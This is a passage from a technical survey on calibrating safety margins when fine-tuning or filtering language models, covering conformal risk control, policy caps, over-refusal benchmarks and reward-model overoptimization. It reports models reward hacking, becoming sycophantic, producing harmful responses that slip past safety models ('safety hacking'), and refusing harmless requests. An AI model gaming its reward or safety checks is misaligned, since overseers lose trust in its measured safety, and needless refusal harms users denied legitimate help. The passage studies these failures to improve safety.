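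If the loss can rise as settings become more cautious, the guarantee can fail badly, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose a team has 3,000 examples, a tolerance of 1%, and a list of settings that all have a true harm rate of 1.3%, followed by one that refuses everything. If the results for different settings are independent, each unsafe setting has about a 6% chance of producing 29 or fewer harmful responses, which is enough to pass. With ten unsafe settings, the expected harm rate is about 0.6%, because the team often has to refuse everything. With 100, at least one almost always passes by luck, and the expected rate is 1.3%, which exceeds the tolerance. This is the selection effect again, and a loss that never rises with caution protects against it.

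One remedy is to give each example, at every setting, the worst loss it has at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but can make the result far too strict. Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the original rule and work out how much the expected loss could exceed the tolerance. For $m$ settings, the excess is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

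provided that the most cautious setting truly meets the tolerance. With 100 settings and 3,000 examples, this is about 3.3 percentage points, more than three times the team's whole tolerance. The team would need about 31,700 examples before subtracting the excess left any tolerance at all. The formula is loose for rare harms because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the paper includes tighter versions that use the observed variance. But Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that no argument can remove the dependence on $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$ for this rule in general.

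The excess is often much smaller in practice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves that it depends on stability, meaning how much the loss on an example changes when the team leaves that example out of the calibration. Resampling the calibration data gave an estimated excess of 0.6 points for an image classifier that abstains when unsure, and 0.007 points for a model that outlines tumours. A 0.6-point correction is minor at the classifier's error target of 10%, but it would use up more than half of a 1% tolerance. No one has yet proved that the resampled estimate is reliable.

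### Conformal Policy Control

A team can also calibrate how far a fine-tuned model may move from a safe one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues start with a safe policy whose harm rate is already within the tolerance and an optimized policy whose harm rate is unknown. They combine the two by limiting how much more likely any response can become:

$$\pi_c(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x),\;c\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

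The number $c$ caps the *likelihood ratio*, which is the response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here is an example with three possible responses and a cap of 2.

| Response | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 33.3% |
| B | 19% | 40% | 63.3% |
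| C | 1% | 40% | 3.3% |

Like the optimized policy, the capped policy gives B more often than A, but it rarely gives C, which the safe policy hardly ever gave. A drift penalty limits only the average drift, so a few responses can still become far more likely.

To choose the cap, the team labels responses from the safe policy. It gives each one a weight $w_i$, which is the response's probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. The team starts with a very small cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it for as long as

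$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\;\le\;\alpha$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on response $i$ and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight a new response could have. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The team stops before the first cap that fails, even if a larger one would pass.

The capped policy then needs no training of its own, because the system can sample from it using *rejection sampling*. The optimized policy proposes a response, and the system accepts it with probability $c\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{opt}}$, or always if this value is above 1. In the example, it always accepts A, accepts B 95% of the time and accepts C 5% of the time. It rejects 40% of proposals overall and tries again after each rejection. The team can change its tolerance without retraining either model, but the system has to generate more text.

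The weights limit how far the policy can move. If 3,000 examples have an average weight of 1 and the largest possible weight is 3.3, as in the table, the allowance for the new response uses about 0.11 percentage points of the 1% tolerance. A largest weight of just over 30 would use all of it. Long responses can have much higher ratios. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. Calibration would therefore probably keep the capped policy close to the safe one for full-length answers.

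The theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example is replaced by another. With a tolerance of 1% and a largest loss of 1, a typical change of 1% in the cap would add almost a full percentage point to the bound. The theorem also assumes exact weights, whereas the practical algorithm approximates them, and that users send the same mix of prompts as before.

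Prinster and colleagues tested the cap itself in two of the three experiments in their main paper. The other tested their cautious search order on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The system removed claims whose confidence was below a threshold, to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits, this share was on average at or below every target, and the answers kept at least as many true claims as with Learn then Test or with losses adjusted so that they never rise.

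In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The cap kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the cap.

Only the third experiment fine-tuned a language model. The model had 14 million parameters and wrote 32-symbol sequences as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon broke the design rules. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model spent fewer attempts on invalid ones. These results support the method for short outputs and high tolerances, conditions very different from a 1% harm limit on chat responses.

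### Filters and routers for language models

Several groups have applied conformal calibration to larger language models without retraining them. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites work by Chen et al. (2025) that controls tail risks, such as toxicity, in line with human judgements of risk. Its own method decides when to rely on a helpful or cheap *Primary* model and when to consult a safer or more accurate *Guardian*, which can be another model or a person.

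The Primary scores each possible answer. If the top-scoring answer leads all the others by more than a threshold $\lambda$, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers within $\lambda$ of the top score. For example, if the Primary scores two replies 0.9 and 0.6, the system uses the first reply when $\lambda$ is 0.2, but the Guardian chooses between them when $\lambda$ is 0.4. Raising $\lambda$ never removes an answer from the Guardian's choices, so it never increases the loss, and the ordinary rule applies.

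Overman and Bayati tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using 400 questions for calibration. GPT-4.1 nano was the Primary and GPT-4.1 the Guardian. The allowed loss is the drop in accuracy compared with always using the Guardian.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions sent to Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
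| Allowed loss of 25 points | 62.1% | 28% | $0.19 |
| Allowed loss of 10 points | 76.6% | 62% | $0.41 |
| Allowed loss of 5 points | 80.6% | 79% | $0.52 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

At an allowed loss of 10 points, the method was 3.1 points more accurate than choosing between the models at random for the same cost, but at 25 points it was 1.1 points less accurate. Another test used 3,552 pairs of replies from the Safe RLHF project in which the more helpful reply was the more harmful one. The average excess harm stayed within every limit, but the Guardian in this test was a rule that read the human severity labels, so it never made a mistake. The method can only choose from a list of answers, so free-form text would need a new loss function.

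Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) handle free-form text in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. Earlier methods deleted doubtful claims from a finished answer, which can leave it incoherent. The new method samples whole answers and keeps those whose claims together score above a calibrated threshold, and it can abstain. In tests on biographies and mathematics, the researchers report more useful answers than deletion gave under the same guarantee.

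None of these methods can make a bad model useful by filtering alone. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much a filter must withhold. Let $\mu$ be the model's harm rate before filtering and $\alpha$ the largest acceptable rate among released responses. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only harmful responses, must satisfy

$$\text{share withheld}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

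If a model's harm rate is 5% and the limit is 1%, a filter must withhold at least 4% of responses. For a model that is harmful on 35% of adversarial prompts, like the smaller Qwen model before constrained fine-tuning, the minimum on those prompts is 34%. A real filter must withhold more, and how much more depends on how well its score separates good responses from bad ones. On two question-answering datasets, Kotte found that scores based on token probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 60% of the time, while agreement among repeated answers did so about 81% of the time.

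Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target, with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. At targets of up to 20%, the best of three confidence bounds certified 80 of them, or 11%, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Kotte's guarantee is a high-probability one, despite the name "conformal risk control". When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The unfiltered error rates on the new datasets were at least 40%, so even a perfectly adapted filter would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target.

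It also matters whether a limit applies to released responses or to all prompts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 20% among the answers it gives but only 2% over all questions. The filter in the running example limits harm over all prompts, so it could release only a few responses, a large share of them harmful, and still meet a 1% limit.

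### Why a conformal margin can fail inside an optimizer

All the filters above leave the model's weights alone. A more ambitious idea is to calculate a conformal margin once and then optimize against the padded constraint. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, do this for engineering problems whose variables can be whole numbers or continuous quantities. For an upper limit, their method, C-MICL, requires

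$$\hat h(x)+\hat q\,\hat u(x)\;\le\;\text{limit}$$

where $\hat h(x)$ is the learned prediction for decision $x$, $\hat u(x)$ is a second model's estimate of the likely error, and $\hat q$ is a multiplier from split conformal prediction. The margin is therefore wider where the predictions are less reliable.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that, among decisions that meet the true limit and separately among those that don't, passing the padded constraint is independent of whether the margin covers the error. But the two are directly linked for unsafe decisions, which can pass only if the margin fails to cover their error. The selection effect makes an optimizer more likely to choose decisions where the margin fails in this way.

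Thind and colleagues were studying this kind of problem when they found that a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered only 17% of optimized decisions. They used simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a city water network, which let them check whether a decision truly met the limit. The table shows how often the optimizer's decision broke the true limit, averaged over five runs of 200 optimization problems each.

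| Simulation | No margin | With conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin hardly helped, and in 6 of the 15 runs it made violations more frequent. To check whether the learned constraint was simply less accurate near the limit, Thind and colleagues compared the optimizer's decisions on the first two simulations with random inputs equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimizer's decisions less often than the random inputs, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so most of the lost coverage came from the optimizer's choices.

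Their counterexample shows how this can happen even with perfect calibration. A decision consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. The true limit is $u+v\le1$, but the learned constraint omits $u$ and requires only $v\le1$, so its error is $u$. If the calibration points are spread evenly over the unit square, a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of the errors, and the padded constraint is $v\le0.1$.

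Suppose the optimizer's objective always increases with $v$. In problems where it also increases with $u$, the optimizer chooses $u=1$ and $v=0.1$, which add up to 1.1 and break the limit. In problems where it decreases with $u$, the optimizer chooses $u=0$ and stays well within the limit. The share of unsafe decisions is therefore the share of problems of the first kind, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the margin to 0.99 reduces the excess from 0.1 to 0.01 but doesn't make violations rarer. In a language model, $u$ could stand for a kind of harm that the cost model doesn't detect and the reward model scores highly.

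Reweighting the calibration data, as in Conformal Policy Control, can't fix this. When the limit binds, an optimizer returns decisions exactly on the boundary. If the errors vary continuously, a random calibration sample has zero probability of landing there, so there are no boundary samples to reweight. Conformal Policy Control avoids this problem because its cap keeps the new policy close enough to the safe policy that the safe policy's data can be reweighted.

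An alternative is to set a stricter tolerance. Reducing it from 10% to 1% protected the optimizer's decisions when the learned constraint was a simple formula, but made the value of those decisions 20% to 26% worse. When the constraint was a neural network, coverage still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of its target.

### Calibrating on the optimizer's own decisions

Thind and colleagues propose *Selected-Risk Calibration*, which tests a margin on the decisions it leads to. They start with margins of several shapes, from constant to fully proportional to the estimated error, and adjust them so that all give up the same amount of value. They solve a set of new optimization problems with each shape and choose the shape with the fewest violations. Finally, they fix that margin, solve another set of new problems, and certify the margin if an upper confidence bound on the violation rate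 is within the target.

In their study, the target violation rate was 12%, and each certification used 300 problems. Because they were certifying 40 margins, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which allowed at most 19 violations per margin. They then tested 30 of the margins on 200 further problems each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected margins had rates of 13% to 20%. When they repeated the certification of all 40 margins with new problems, only one decision changed.

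They also designed a correction learned from errors at the optimizer's own decisions and compared it with other margins that gave up the same amount of value. The correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. At the largest budget, its violation rates on the three simulations were 7%, 8% and 10%, compared with 33%, 34% and 44% for C-MICL. Retraining C-MICL's error estimate on the same additional data reduced C-MICL's rates to 12%, 23% and 43%, so the extra data explain only part of the advantage. On the water network, where the learned constraint was very accurate, some simpler margins did slightly better.

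The method requires additional labelling. For each level of value given up, choosing among five shapes took 1,500 simulator checks and certification took another 300, for a total of 1,800. A certificate also applies only to the optimizer and settings that the team tested, and to problems drawn from the same source.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

These were engineering problems with five or eight variables, and a simulator gave a definite answer about every decision. A language model chooses among far more possible responses, and the people who label them can disagree. It also produces each response with some probability instead of returning a single best one, so the proof that reweighting is impossible doesn't apply directly, although the weights may be too large to be useful.

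A strong drift penalty towards a safe reference model may reduce the loss of coverage. When Thind and colleagues added a similar penalty, which pulled the optimizer towards a decision known to be safe, the margin eventually covered every optimized decision in 28 of 30 runs. But nobody has measured how much coverage a conformal margin loses during language-model fine-tuning.

If a team calculates a margin from the reference model's responses and then trains against it, the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the trained model's responses, because they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. To get the full guarantee, the team can finish training, collect the trained model's responses to held-out prompts, have people label them, and use them to calibrate a filter. The responses should come from the complete system, including any best-of-N selection and any fallback model.

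Calibrating a *training* margin this way would take much more compute, because each candidate margin requires its own fine-tuning run. It would also require more labels, since 300 responses are too few to test a 1% limit reliably. With 3,000 responses for each of five candidates and another 3,000 for the final test, the team would need 18,000 human labels. It could avoid most of this labeling by narrowing down the candidates with the cost model and using human labels only for the final test, but the selection effect could then influence the choice of candidate.

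## What happens when the margin is too large

A model that refuses every request meets any limit on harm, so a safety test can't reveal that the margin is too large. The team has to check separately for over-refusal, evasive answers, poor task performance, and a procedure that never approves a model.

### Measuring over-refusal

Most models refuse few ordinary requests, so benchmarks for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones with a similar structure. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts.

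In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on these and two other benchmarks. Llama-2 refused the Python question, saying it would not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". Refusal rates depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 4.2% in XSTest and 2.8% in BOLD, a set of ordinary prompts taken from Wikipedia. These rates are useful for comparing versions of one model, but they don't estimate how often it would refuse a team's own users.

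Over-refusal is easier to measure automatically than harmful compliance. Over-refusal rates from two AI judges of different model families correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

The harmless test prompts should differ from those used in training. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) taught models to refuse harmful requests about images and included harmless examples to prevent over-refusal. No fine-tuned model refused more than 5.3% of harmless prompts from the domains covered in training. But on MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless image questions that look risky, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

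### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless phrases that often appear in harmful requests. Safety training pairs these requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with everything the requests have in common, including the harmless phrases. For instance, if many harmful requests begin with a role-play, the model may start refusing role-play.

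In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They generated 64 responses from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 prompts that disguised a harmful request, and kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes, but not always, produced a harmful response. Then they fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half or a random half of these prompts, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own harmless responses. In a second version, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts worded like them, each paired with a proper answer.

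| Training | Successful attacks | Refused: harmless, worded like attacks | Refused: plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Attacks only | 2–3% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Attacks and harmless prompts | 5–8% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of attack-like prompts by only 8 to 10 points, so the attack data caused most of the increase. Mixing in harmless examples lowered those refusals by 29 to 49 points and raised attack success by 3 to 5 points. But the model still refused more harmless prompts than before fine-tuning. On a second attack benchmark, the version trained on the random half with harmless examples gave harmful responses to 4.4% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the original model, so the safety gain on that test had disappeared.

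Because this experiment varied the training data rather than a numerical margin, it doesn't show how many more refusals an extra point of margin would cause. It does show how much over-refusal can result when the training examples don't teach the model to answer harmless requests. With a constrained method, the equivalent of adding harmless examples is adding a second limit on refusals, as Hounie and colleagues did for each harmless prompt.

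### Evasive answers, lost skill and no approved model

Counting only outright refusals misses answers that avoid part of the question. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a new safety method with ordinary safety fine-tuning on 1,000 hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts. The new method refused outright on 30.1% of prompts and partially on 9.7%, compared with 39.9% and 1.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its refusal rate is therefore almost 10 points lower if we count only outright refusals, but only about 1 point lower if we count both kinds.

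Length is a poor way to find partial refusals. Their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 2,787 for full answers and 48 for outright refusals. Some partial refusals still answer a harmless reading of the prompt, so people need to read a sample. Another warning sign is a drop in helpfulness scores among responses that were already safe. Pandit and colleagues saw this with a penalty weight of 30, which pushed many borderline but safe responses into the low-reward region.

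When a model loses skill, its accuracy is lower than plain fine-tuning would give, as happened to the smaller Qwen model on GSM8K under a chance constraint. The team should count how many of the failures are refusals, because wrong answers point to a different fault. Refusals can also rise while skill stays the same. When Shayegani and colleagues added 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects in images, the Qwen model's accuracy at that task stayed at about 65%, but it refused more harmless questions on MOSSBench.

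If a procedure keeps returning "no solution found", the team should compare the estimated harm rates with the limit. An estimate above the limit suggests that the model isn't safe enough. If the estimates are below the limit and only the upper bounds exceed it, the margin is causing the failures, and more labelled prompts would shrink it.

### Tightening the limit itself

A margin acts in training as a stricter limit, so an experiment that varies the limit gives more direct evidence. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images and text, with one limit on harmful help and another on refusals of harmless prompts. Han kept the refusal limit at 10% and tried three harm limits.

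| Harm limit | Harmful help on test prompts | Harmless test prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 3% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3% |

Stricter limits reduced harm without a visible rise in over-refusal. However, the test had only 100 harmless prompts, and with three refusals in 100, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence. Each row comes from a single run, and under the 5% limit the estimated harm rate in training was still 9% when the run ended. The second limit may also have helped keep over-refusal low. When Han instead instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, harmful help fell to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of the harmless prompts.

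In Han's study, the model that scored the responses overstated the refusal rate by 16 points. With a limit of 10%, this error acted like a 16-point margin, so meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. This impossible requirement could be recognised during training because the multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless prompts. The needless pressure against refusing raised the rate of harmful help on adversarial prompts to 7.6% over three runs, compared with 4.8% after Han corrected the scores using labelled responses.

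A multiplier that keeps rising without levelling off is therefore a reason to check the margin, but the rise can have another cause. Han used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. The standard version of GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, and this cancelled the multiplier's effect on harmful prompts. As a result, the multiplier rose without making the policy safer.

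The theory suggests that each extra unit of margin costs at least as much as the one before. Chittepu and colleagues show that, with the reward and cost models fixed, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by

$$e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}$$

and rescales them to add up to 1. The limit affects this policy only through the multiplier $\lambda$, so changing the margin moves the policy along a single curve. Since $\lambda$ is also the shadow price of the limit, and it never falls as the limit tightens, doubling a margin at least doubles its cost. If costs are normally distributed and unrelated to reward, and the reference model sits exactly at the limit, doubling the margin quadruples the cost.

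*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when steering a model's output without fine-tuning. Raising a threshold improved results on one reward and worsened them on another, until the improvement levelled off.

### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

A better cost model can change the curve itself. Suppose a filter withholds responses that score above a threshold, and the scores of harmless and harmful responses are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of *harmless* responses that the filter must withhold.

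| Gap between average harmful and harmless costs | If it releases 10% of harmful responses | If it releases 5% | If it releases 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5% |

A larger margin moves the filter right along a row, while a cost model that better separates harmful from harmless responses moves it down a column, so the team can reduce harm, over-refusal or both.

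The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas is consistent with this. On OR-Bench, the correlation between how often the 21 models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones was −0.03. If the models differed only in their margins, the ones that refused more harmless prompts should have complied with fewer harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts complied with |
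|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek look like two ends of a trade-off, but Qwen did far better than Airavata on both measures, which a difference in margin alone can't explain.

However, the comparison can't prove the point, because the models also differ in training data, size and age, and nobody varied a margin or a cost model while keeping the rest fixed. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.46 to 0.41 across 21 models. Leaving out Airavata changes the correlation to about −0.38, which may indicate a trade-off but could still be due to chance.

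Pandit and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing the cost model while keeping the moving multiplier. With the new cost model, more responses were safe, and more were both safe and helpful. But the share of safe responses that were also helpful fell from about 93% to 87%, so some of the gain may have come from greater caution. A stronger test would train policies at several margins with each cost model and compare the two curves.

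Other changes can also improve the trade-off. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, its candidates for the next word still include words that could begin a proper answer. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an instruction to be extremely cautious, then uses the difference to make refusal more or less likely, depending on the prompt. Across five benchmarks, refusals of harmless prompts fell by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%.

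### Groups whose names trigger refusals

A model with an acceptable average refusal rate can still refuse harmless statements about some groups much more often. Al Hasan and Biswas also used ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to one message whose writer was proud to be Jewish.

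They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from harmful content. The clearest case is Airavata, which complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% overall. But most of the other models complied with these prompts no more often than with harmful prompts overall, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

A uniform margin can widen these gaps. Suppose harmless responses have normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 2. Their average cost is −4 on most topics, but −2.5 when they mention a particular group. A filter with a threshold of 0 would withhold 2.3% of the harmless responses on most topics and 10.6% of those that mention the group. Adding a margin of 1 would raise these figures to 6.7% and 22.7%. The team could measure the difference in scores using labelled harmless responses about each group, then correct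 it in the cost model before adding a margin.

### A deployed filter: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system sent these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Filtering requests at the time of use differs from fine-tuning, but both require developers to choose how many harmless requests to wrongly restrict.

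At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct detections and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers kept switching to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused or rerouted some of their prompts.

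*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter especially broad at launch, blocking almost all biology requests, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, and biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still caught everything the old one had rightly caught, at least 85% of the earlier rerouting was false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on dangerous content but published no miss rate, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the classifier better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from a smaller margin.

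Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Even so, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

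## What happens when the margin is too small

When the margin is too small, the learned cost can stay under the limit while true harm rises. This is harder to notice than a margin that is too large, which users notice because the model refuses their requests.

Early in training, the policy stops producing the harmful responses that the cost model detects, so measured cost and true harm both fall. Once the measured cost reaches its target, the selection effect can push true harm back up, because harmful responses that the cost model misses become more common if they earn high rewards.

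Suppose the share of responses that the cost model flags falls from 3% to 0.8% and stays there, and the share that is harmful but unflagged then rises from 0.1% to 1%. If every flagged response is harmful, the total share of harmful responses falls from 3.1% to 0.9% and then climbs to 1.8%. A team tracking only the flagged share would miss the rise.

### Overoptimized reward models

Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from reward models, where researchers call it *overoptimization*. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but the responses improve by human judgement only for a while and then often get worse.

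Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels at every step. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

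$$\text{best-of-}n:\;\; d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ how quickly errors in the small model eat into it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

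Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A drift penalty acted like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better.

A year later, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used the peak as a constraint in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. For each reward they found the *proxy point*, the value beyond which increases made the replies worse. The most successful method kept the trained model close to the original while holding both rewards at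 their proxy points.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried thresholds 10% lower and 10% higher. With the lower thresholds, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With the higher ones, which correspond to a margin that is too small, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. They tested only one small model on one dataset, and used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human judgement. They also needed that measure of quality to find the proxy points, just as setting a safety margin requires human labels.

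Neither paper gave a rule for how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm itself, so a tenfold increase in comparisons would raise the limit by about 2.3. A plain logarithm fitted the gains almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in fine-tuning.

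Exploitation can also spread between tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a reward model on code. The policy also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with users), although its training didn't directly reward this.

### Direct evidence on safety models

Reward models and cost models make similar kinds of error, but training keeps pushing the reward up, whereas it only has to keep the cost below a limit. Results about reward models therefore may not apply to cost models.

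Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a learned safety limit directly. Their system draws $N$ responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. *Safety hacking* is their term for returning a response that passes the safety model but is truly unsafe. Let $\psi$ be the chance that a single response is harmful, passes the safety model, and earns more reward than any harmless response that passes. Then

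$$P(\text{harmful response returned})\;\ge\;1-(1-\psi)^N$$

If $\psi$ is 1%, this is at least 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. This can happen even when the safety model is very accurate on average. In one constructed case, only 0.1% of responses are harmful and pass, yet with 3,000 candidates the system returns a harmful one 95% of the time. These failures require harmful responses to earn the highest rewards. If harmless ones do, drawing more candidates need not increase the harm. In experiments with language models, safety hacking rose with $N$ because a harmful response that had passed became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

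Keeping the policy close to the reference model limits the damage, but the guarantee is weak. If a share $\kappa$ of the reference model's passing responses is harmful, Wachi and colleagues prove that the share under a new policy is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $C$ is the coverage number from pessimistic methods, calculated on passing responses only. With $\kappa=0.5\%$ and $C=2$, the bound is 7.6%. To guarantee a 1% limit, $C$ would have to be at most 1.005, which leaves the policy almost no room to change.

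Reinforcement learning against a safety judge has given more encouraging results. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, as measured by their main reference classifier. The fall was statistically clear in seven runs, and under their protocol the other four go to a human audit. In one version, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. The results also depended on the form of the reward and the choice of judge. Besides the rise with a yes-or-no reward, undetected harm increased in one of two runs with WildGuard, an open classifier, as the judge, but only when measured by a second reference model.

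Direct evidence about language models is therefore limited and mixed. Neither study had people label responses throughout training under a limit on average cost, which would be needed to observe a Safe RLHF margin failing. Chittepu and colleagues note that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, but they used the learned cost to measure its failures at strict limits. The clearest demonstration comes from Li and colleagues' simulated robots, whose true cost ended above the limit in five of six tasks.

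### Harmless data can weaken safety

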